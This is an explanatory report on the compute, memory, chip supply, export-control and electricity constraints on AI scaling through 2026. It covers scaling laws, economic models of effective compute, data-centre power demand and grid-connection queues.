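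A widely used later version combines parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. E is the error that no model can eliminate, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from many training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the compute required depends on both N and D.

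If α and β are both 0.3, a tenfold larger model halves the second term, and tenfold more data halves the third. Doing both cuts the error above the floor in half and takes a hundred times the compute. A larger model can make up for some missing data, but if the two terms start out equal and no more data is available, even an infinitely large model can remove only half of the error above the floor.

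A model with lower prediction error usually performs better, but the formula doesn't predict which tasks it will learn or how reliably it will do them.

Better algorithms loosen the physical limit by raising effective compute. A developer whose algorithms need a third as many operations for the same result has tripled its effective compute without buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this gain, which range from 1.5-fold to threefold a year for initial training alone and from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

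Those gains are not equally available to everyone. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts yearly progress in initial training at 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Finding better algorithms also uses a lot of compute. By another estimate they cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A severe chip shortage could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that is expected to relieve it.

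### From investment to effective compute

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates how much effective compute money can buy, starting from the price of computation. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year, or about 10¹⁸ per dollar. If a dollar of hardware buys H operations a year and software efficiency is S, one effective operation a year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Research raises both H and S, but more slowly as each nears an assumed maximum.

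Large orders cost more per chip, because factories and suppliers cannot expand overnight. GATE represents this with adjustment costs. If g is the year's new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock, its formula implies that buyers pay this multiple of the ordinary price:

((1 + kg)^χ − 1) / (χkg)

The constant k sets the size of the effect, and χ sets how sharply costs rise with speed. Epoch considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. With k = 1 and χ = 3, chosen only for illustration, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.1 times the ordinary price, doubling it costs 2.3 times, and quadrupling it costs seven times. Spreading the doubling evenly over two years would cut the total cost by about 37%, ignoring wear and falling chip prices.

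The stock of effective compute C then changes according to

change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − δC + I × H × S

where δ is the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, about 30% a year, and I is investment in new hardware, valued at ordinary prices. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only through new purchases. If software efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would roughly double even if nobody bought another chip.

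GATE also caps usable compute because computation produces heat. The cap is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, equal to the output of nearly seven quadrillion H100s, which is far too high to matter in the next decade. GATE treats nearer obstacles much less explicitly. The part of the model that produces effective compute leaves out data. Power lines, transformers and chip factories can enter only through the general adjustment cost. Natural resources appear in the formula for the whole economy, but with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a fixed supply slows growth without stopping it. Users can change the weight on those resources, but in the standard formula this does not create a hard physical limit.

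The model also assumes that a single benevolent planner divides society's money and compute optimally, whereas real companies compete for the same chips and cannot see one another's plans.

### Physical headroom

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats infrastructure as a hard limit. A developer can deploy a system with capability x at time t only if

C_req(x, t) ≤ C_phys(t)

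where C_req is the compute that the capability requires and C_phys is the effective compute that power, cooling, networks and buildings can support. Physical headroom is C_phys divided by C_req at the moment when software alone would allow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of task. Headroom of 2 means that infrastructure could support twice the compute required, while anything below 1 means that AGI has to wait.

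Burtsev's example assumes that artificial superintelligence, a much higher threshold, needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and that physical compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. With F as the headroom, infrastructure reaches the higher requirement after

ln(100/F) / 0.25 years

With no spare capacity at the start (F = 1), the wait is 18.4 years. This assumes that the 25% growth rate compounds continuously, which gives 28% growth a year. If it compounded once a year, the wait would be nearly 21 years.

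Burtsev applies the limit to a scenario in which software takes 11.8 years to get from the lower threshold to the higher one. The delay is the extra time that infrastructure adds.

| Headroom at AGI | Years until infrastructure supports superintelligence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | none |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 18.4 | 6.6 years |
| 0.75 | 19.6 | 7.7 years |

With headroom of 0.75, AGI itself arrives about 14 months late. These results match the pattern Burtsev reports for headroom of 8, 2 and 0.75.

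The growth rate affects the wait far more than the initial headroom does. Doubling the headroom shortens the 18.4-year wait by 2.8 years, whereas doubling the growth rate halves it. A growth rate of 0.25 a year is slow by recent standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it a hundredfold in less than four years. If physical compute grew at only 0.25 a year but better algorithms cut the compute required by two-thirds each year, the wait would be about three and a half years.

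The 18-year figure depends on the hundredfold requirement and the growth rate, both of which Burtsev presents as assumptions. The wait would be that long only if growth in physical compute collapsed and better algorithms did nothing to make up for it. Such a collapse is possible, since a shortage of power or money could end the rapid growth in chips, but getting no help from algorithms would break with the whole recent record of algorithmic progress.

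### Moving limits, prices and substitution

Relieving one constraint usually exposes another. Suppose a company has enough chips to serve 100 million users, enough cooling for 80 million and enough electricity for 60 million. Doubling its electricity raises the number of users it can serve by a third, to 80 million, because cooling becomes the constraint. Doubling the cooling as well adds only another 20 million, because the company then runs out of chips. A forecaster who considered electricity alone would have expected the first doubling to bring the total to 120 million.

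Research has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model development until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress. Some parts can also be improved only so far. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, no programmer or AI can more than double its efficiency.

Economists disagree about how long such weak links would restrain the economy. When Jones and Tonetti extend historical patterns of automation into the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), finds that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads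 across tasks fast enough. The answer depends mainly on how fast people and machines remove the remaining weak links. The history that Jones and Tonetti use is a reasonable guide to that speed only if AI resembles earlier machines, and their paper is still a preliminary draft.

Prices help to remove bottlenecks. Bottlenecks "earn high returns" (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), which gives investors a reason to supply more of the scarce input, and its higher price gives buyers a reason to use less. If electricity doubles in price relative to chips, a firm with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them cuts the electricity it uses per chip by about 29%. With an elasticity of 2, it cuts that use by 75%. If it must use the two in fixed proportions, it can't cut it at all.

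In the first months after a shortage appears, a high price mostly determines who gets the existing supply. Later, companies replace equipment and suppliers build new plants, so the long-run elasticity is usually higher than the short-run one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, capital and labour substitute for each other more easily once firms can reassign tasks from workers to machines.

Some limits do not respond to price. If a grid operator connects projects in the order they applied, a higher bid does not move a data centre up the queue. Technical substitution also has limits. GATE assumes that a developer can make up for a tenfold smaller training run by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. This works only over a limited range, rarely more than a few factors of ten. For tasks beyond that range, the developer has to train a larger model.

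Hard limits matter most when they interrupt a feedback loop. In one such loop, better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys compute, and the compute makes AI better. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Each elasticity is the percentage rise in one quantity caused by a 1% rise in the one before. Suppose that 1% more capability raises revenue by 2%, 1% more revenue raises compute purchases by 1%, and 1% more compute raises capability by 0.3%. The product is 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop speeds up progress but cannot keep progress accelerating by itself.

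Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute rises one-for-one with revenue and that this spending buys more compute. If no site can get power, extra revenue buys no usable compute. The link between revenue and compute then falls to zero, and so does the product of all the links, however fast revenue grows.

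## Compute: chips, memory and how they are shared out

In 2024 and 2025, companies building AI data centres most often ran short of electricity, but in 2026 they ran short of chips. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" between the two, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. A power shortage can also help cause a later chip shortage, because companies that expect to have no power for new chips order fewer of them, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

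### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. A new design takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Most designers then send the plans to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to etch features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

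AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. HBM consists of ordinary memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly, and it is the most expensive part of an AI chip. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into servers, which are installed in data centres.

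| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia designed over 66% of computing capacity in use | a year or longer per design |
| Lithography machines | ASML | sole maker | |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | about 90% of the most advanced chips | two to four years or more per factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all of it | several years per factory |
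| Advanced packaging | TSMC | nearly every major AI chip | capacity grew about fivefold in 2024 and 2025 |
| Installation | cloud companies | five companies own 71% of AI compute | weeks to three months |

A chip takes months to make. In Epoch AI's model of the supply chain, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Adding capacity takes longer. A new factory needs a clean room, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, and clean rooms take years to build. In early 2025, TSMC used about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips, its most advanced type in volume production. Since late 2025 it has used nearly all of that capacity, and at times more than 100%, partly by postponing maintenance. It has already sold all the output of a planned factory in Arizona on which construction had not begun by the spring of 2026.

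The main limit on AI chip production has moved from packaging and memory to advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits that year, and AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year, however, it would take up the whole supply in about three years. Wafers became scarce sooner than that because the newest AI chips all need the same 3-nanometre production lines.

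TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips. They had reason to be cautious, because a factory that opens during a slump can lose billions. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. The company now plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but most of the resulting chips will arrive years later.

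### Installed compute

Epoch AI counts the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of low-precision (8-bit) operations a chip can perform per second by the number for an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The sales figures are estimates because chip companies rarely publish exact volumes. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high estimate for an individual chip is typically twice the low one.

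Total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. New sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Recent sales make up most of the total, so its growth rate should fall towards that of sales. The total tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents date from that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, or 2.7 times the previous year's. There are signs that sales growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

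Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Owners often rent their compute to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
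|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together these five used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of what was running. Much of the rest was probably used to select the advertisements and videos people see, or to run smaller companies' models. The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total.

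H100-equivalents are a poor measure of how many users chips can serve, because answering questions depends heavily on memory speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

### The memory shortage

The memory shortage grew out of a glut. During the pandemic, buyers who feared running out of chips placed duplicate orders, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that did not exist. Memory makers lost money and cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies began to need much more memory. They had reason to be cautious, because earlier booms and busts had reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

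Demand for AI chips then reduced the supply of memory for other products. Phones, laptops and servers use DRAM, the standard working memory, and HBM is made of DRAM too. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces much less memory overall. Each new generation of AI chip also carries more HBM. In earlier decades, manufacturers could have made up some of the lost output by fitting more memory on each wafer, but those improvements have stalled. Stockpiling probably tightened supply further. In late 2024, buyers other than the main chip designers took about 38% of the HBM supply, which Epoch AI connects with reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of American export controls.

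CNAS found that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, while prices for the flash memory used in long-term storage rose by more than 300%. A basic DRAM chip for laptops reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives the clearest evidence that supply barely responded. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments rose only about 4%. Average revenue per unit was therefore about 4.5 times as high, though some of that rise may reflect a shift towards expensive HBM. The factories were already full, so higher prices mostly affected which buyers got the memory.

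The shortage hurt makers of cheap devices most. In early 2026, analysts expected it to shrink the PC market by 11% that year and the smartphone market by 13%. By August, the research firm IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7%, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written digest. An IDC analyst had warned that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would become permanently uneconomical. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) describes how buyers of graphics cards for home computers also paid more. Even Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

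The shortage was not easing by late 2026. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that DRAM prices were rising more slowly in the fourth quarter, but manufacturers were still restricting shipments. Industry sources told Han that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. This forecast probably refers to the supply available to ordinary buyers, since cutting total output that much would make little sense at these prices.

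The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the memory shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could continue until 2030. Both companies sell memory and benefit when customers hurry to sign contracts, but a long shortage is plausible because factories take so long to build. The shortage could still end in another glut, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of overcapacity once the new factories open.

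### Dividing a fixed stock

A developer can use the same chips to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' requests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and about half to serve users, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Final training runs use little of the research half, and experiments use most of the rest. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips averaged 40% of full speed, the run took the equivalent of about 78,000 H100s working for a year, or less than 5% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

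Serving users competes with those experiments for chips. Suppose a company uses half its chips for each, and customer demand rises 50%. Without new chips, serving everyone takes 75% of the fleet and halves what is left for research. The company loses revenue if it turns customers away, but it risks a worse model next year if it takes chips from researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that decisions about dividing compute led to the company's "most intense internal conversations".

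Heavy use is also a reason to build smaller models. Running a model on a piece of text takes about a third as many operations as training it on the same text. Serving a model therefore takes more compute than training it once the model has processed more than about three times as much text for users as it was trained on. Halving the number of parameters halves the compute needed for each answer, so a developer that expects many customers may train a smaller model on more data, even if a larger one would learn more efficiently.

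### What users notice

Anthropic tightened its usage limits for Claude in March 2026. Customers working between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays used up their five-hour allowances faster, but their weekly limits stayed the same. The change pushed some work to quieter hours, when chips might otherwise have been idle. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, GitHub at one point stopped accepting new subscribers for Copilot, its programming assistant.

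Other companies gave up products or growth. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked compute, and that Amazon said capacity constraints had limited its growth. It also reports that OpenAI scrapped its video-generation model, though it may have had other reasons for doing so. Delayed releases are harder to document because companies seldom explain them, but in November 2025 Altman said a severe shortage of compute had led OpenAI to hold back new features and models. Showing that scarcity made a particular model smaller is harder still, because outsiders cannot see what the developer would have trained with more chips.

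The shortage raised prices for business customers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic needed capacity so badly that it agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

Academic researchers have less to spend than the largest technology companies. The National AI Research Resource is a programme that gives American researchers access to compute. Congress approved $30 million to fund it for a year in which those companies planned to invest about $690 billion, or about 23,000 times as much.

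### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, which makes it harder for China to produce its own chips. Huawei, which has to use a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

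By spring 2026, American rules allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if the exporter certified that the sales would not divert capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly certify this during a shortage, because the H200 needs the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips. In March, uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales, and Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips that American companies had ordered. This supports the argument that chips sold to China leave fewer for American buyers, at least while the factories are full. Supporters of limited sales argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the development of Chinese alternatives. CNAS replies that Beijing is paying for those alternatives anyway.

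The controls left a gap because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries without importing any. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close it (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

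News outlets disagree about when the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19. The November date is probably right, because EconoTimes attributes it to the agency responsible. Either way, the rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

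The earlier controls seem to have kept China short of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Smuggling reduced the controls' effect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies China had about two million H100-equivalents in total, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

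Some of that difference would exist without the controls, because American technology companies spend so much on data centres. The controls have limited the number of chips in China more clearly than the quality of Chinese models. In an Epoch AI test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Having fewer chips may matter more when a developer has to serve millions of users.

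### Falling costs and rising demand

The same capability gets cheaper every year. Computation per dollar has grown roughly 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. Some of that gain came from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Developers have already cut the bits per number from 32 to 8 or 4, so they have little left to gain this way.

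Better algorithms reduce training costs more than better hardware does. They cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5 each year, which, combined with hardware improvements, lowers the cost of training such a model by about 70% a year. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level chosen, according to Epoch AI.

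Total demand for compute can still rise if people's use grows faster than the cost falls. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for each task by a factor of f, the price falls by the same factor, and the number of tasks people request rises by a factor of f^ε, where ε measures how strongly they respond to price. Total compute then changes by a factor of

f^(ε − 1)

If tasks become ten times cheaper and ε is 1.3, people request 20 times as many and total compute doubles. If ε is 0.7, they request only five times as many and total compute halves.

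Nobody has a reliable figure for ε, and demand also grows for reasons other than price. When a better model appears, many customers switch to it instead of paying less for the old level of performance. Agents process far more text than chatbots because they work through many steps. Developers also keep training larger models, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

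Recent evidence suggests that demand has grown faster than efficiency. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March 2026, although one marketplace may not represent the whole industry. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it. The H100 chip also cost more to rent by spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear.

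## Energy: generation, grid connections and electricity use

A company with chips also needs electricity at the data centre where it plans to run them. A country can generate plenty of electricity but be unable to deliver it to that site, so national generation is a poor guide to how soon a new data centre can open.

### Power, energy and connections

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and engineers measure it in gigawatts (GW) for the largest data centres. Energy is power added up over time, which national statistics usually give in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. A site with a maximum of one gigawatt that averages 70% of that uses 6.1 TWh. A firm connection is a grid operator's commitment to deliver a stated amount of power to a site at any hour, including the hottest afternoon of the year.

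The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures for data centres' electricity use. In 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* projected that all data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, published in April 2026, put their use in 2025 at 485 TWh and projected 950 TWh for 2030. In November, the agency gave a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 6% above the original projection, though some of the difference may come from rounding or a different scenario.

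Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The IEA expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This would raise their share of all data-centre electricity from roughly a third to about half. Ordinary data centres run some AI too, so these figures only approximate AI's share.

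In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if recent trends continue. Running at 70% of that on average, they would use 613 TWh a year, about a third more than the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres worldwide. The gap comes largely from assumptions about how many chips will be made. The IEA bases its projection on server shipments and assumes that yearly shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, whereas Ostrovsky extends a trend in which power requirements roughly double every year.

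Data centres' electricity use is also unevenly distributed, which world totals don't show. Data centres use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. In the United States as a whole, Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* projects that their share will rise from about 5% to about 9% by 2030.

The fuel also depends on the region. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres, coal nearly half for Chinese AI data centres, and renewables about 70% for data centres in the European Union (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Data centres' emissions would rise by 70% while their electricity use doubled, so the average unit of electricity would produce about 15% less CO₂ than today.

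### Energy per query and per agent task

A short question to a chatbot takes very little electricity. Published estimates look inconsistent mainly because they count different things.

| Task | Energy | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | answering the prompt |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | answering the query |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | answering it, plus a share of the energy used to develop the model |
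| Text answer from a medium-sized open-weight model | 0.05 Wh | AI chips only |
| Agent task of four to six model calls, with reasoning | 50 Wh | AI chips only |

The third estimate is Ostrovsky's, and the IEA collected or calculated the others. Even 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) is less than a 10-watt light bulb uses in five minutes.

Chips use only part of a data centre's electricity. The rest goes to other computer equipment, cooling and losses. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, roughly doubles the chip-only figures to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI chips at about 40% of the power in AI data centres, which would mean multiplying by 2.5 instead. The agent task would then use 100 to 125 Wh in total, around 300 times as much as an average ChatGPT query.

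The IEA presents that estimate as an order of magnitude. It comes from tests of an open-weight model under standard conditions, and a commercial service would probably use less energy. The task is also short compared with the day-long jobs that agents now attempt. At the same 10 Wh per call, an agent that made 500 calls would use 5 kWh on chips alone, about a sixth of the electricity an average American household uses in a day. The true figure could be much lower, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. It could also be higher, because an agent rereads more text as a long job goes on.

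Chatbot queries use too little electricity to account for the planned growth in demand. Ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.65 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. Adding one billion agent tasks a day at 50 Wh each would require another 18 TWh a year for the chips alone, five times as much as all the queries. The IEA points out that the companies that publish energy per query have not said how they will divide their future capacity among training, video, agents and other work. Without that breakdown, grid planners have little basis for judging how much of the requested power a site will use.

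### From request to connection

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a stated amount of power at a particular site. The operator then studies whether the grid could supply it securely, for instance at the hour of highest demand with a major line out of service. It also identifies what it would have to build first, such as a new line or substation.

The next step is to order the equipment. Transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a site can use, take years to arrive. The region also needs enough power stations to cover the new load at peak hours, and each new power station needs its own connection study. Some of this work can overlap, but a delay in any part can hold up the whole site.

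| Item | Typical wait, according to the IEA |
|---|---|
| Data centre | two to three years |
| Transformers | two to three years on average |
| Gas turbines | around five years |
| Grid connection | as long as five to ten years in many places |

A company can therefore finish a building years before it has the power to run it.

Queues for grid connections have grown quickly. In Texas, large users had asked the grid operator for around 63 GW by December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total passed 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. If every project in that queue ran at full power all year, it would use about 2,000 TWh, twice what the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according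 to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Developers request grid connections for many projects they will never build. A company that does not know which region will connect it first has good reason to apply in several, and many companies ask for more power than they expect to need. Grid operators cannot tell in advance which requests are serious, so they have to study them all. Alberta, in Canada, received requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and its operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

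Many grid operators are changing their connection rules to clear out speculative requests. Some demand larger deposits or connect projects in order of readiness rather than application date. Others offer non-firm connections, which let a site connect sooner if it cuts its use when the grid is under strain. These changes shorten the queue for serious projects but add no transformers or lines.

### Ways round the queue

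The quickest alternative has been to burn gas on site. Ostrovsky reports that Elon Musk's company xAI used this approach to bring Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis, into operation in 122 days. xAI hastily installed turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers later found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

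On-site gas is harder to use at a larger scale. A site without a grid connection can't draw on other power stations when a turbine fails, so it needs spare generators. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre demands, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a one-gigawatt site. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers already have long waiting lists. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned for American data centres had begun clearing land or building. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that building it is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid.

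Thousands of AI chips in a data centre work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, sometimes by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Batteries smooth these swings and can carry a site through a few hours of shortage, but most run down too quickly to replace a power station for days. Data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Cutting data centres' power use at peak hours may free the most grid capacity for the least money. Grid operators build for the few busiest hours of the year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could free 76 GW for data centres if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. Data centres would lose far less computing time this way than by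 waiting several years for a grid connection.

Few data centres do this yet. Interrupting a large training run is technically difficult, and users will not wait hours for an answer. But a company with several sites can send some requests to another region. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that operators could shift many AI workloads in time or place if prices gave them a reason to. The estimate of 76 GW is best read as the size of the opportunity, since nobody has shown that data centres can respond on that scale.

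Nuclear power will come later. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania under plans to restart a closed reactor there, and Google and Amazon have also signed nuclear deals, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Agreements between data-centre companies and developers of small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. The IEA does not expect the first of those reactors to operate until around 2030.

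Technology companies also have contracts for renewable energy equal to almost half of data centres' current consumption. But a company that buys enough solar power to match its yearly use still needs another source every night, so these contracts do not replace a firm grid connection.

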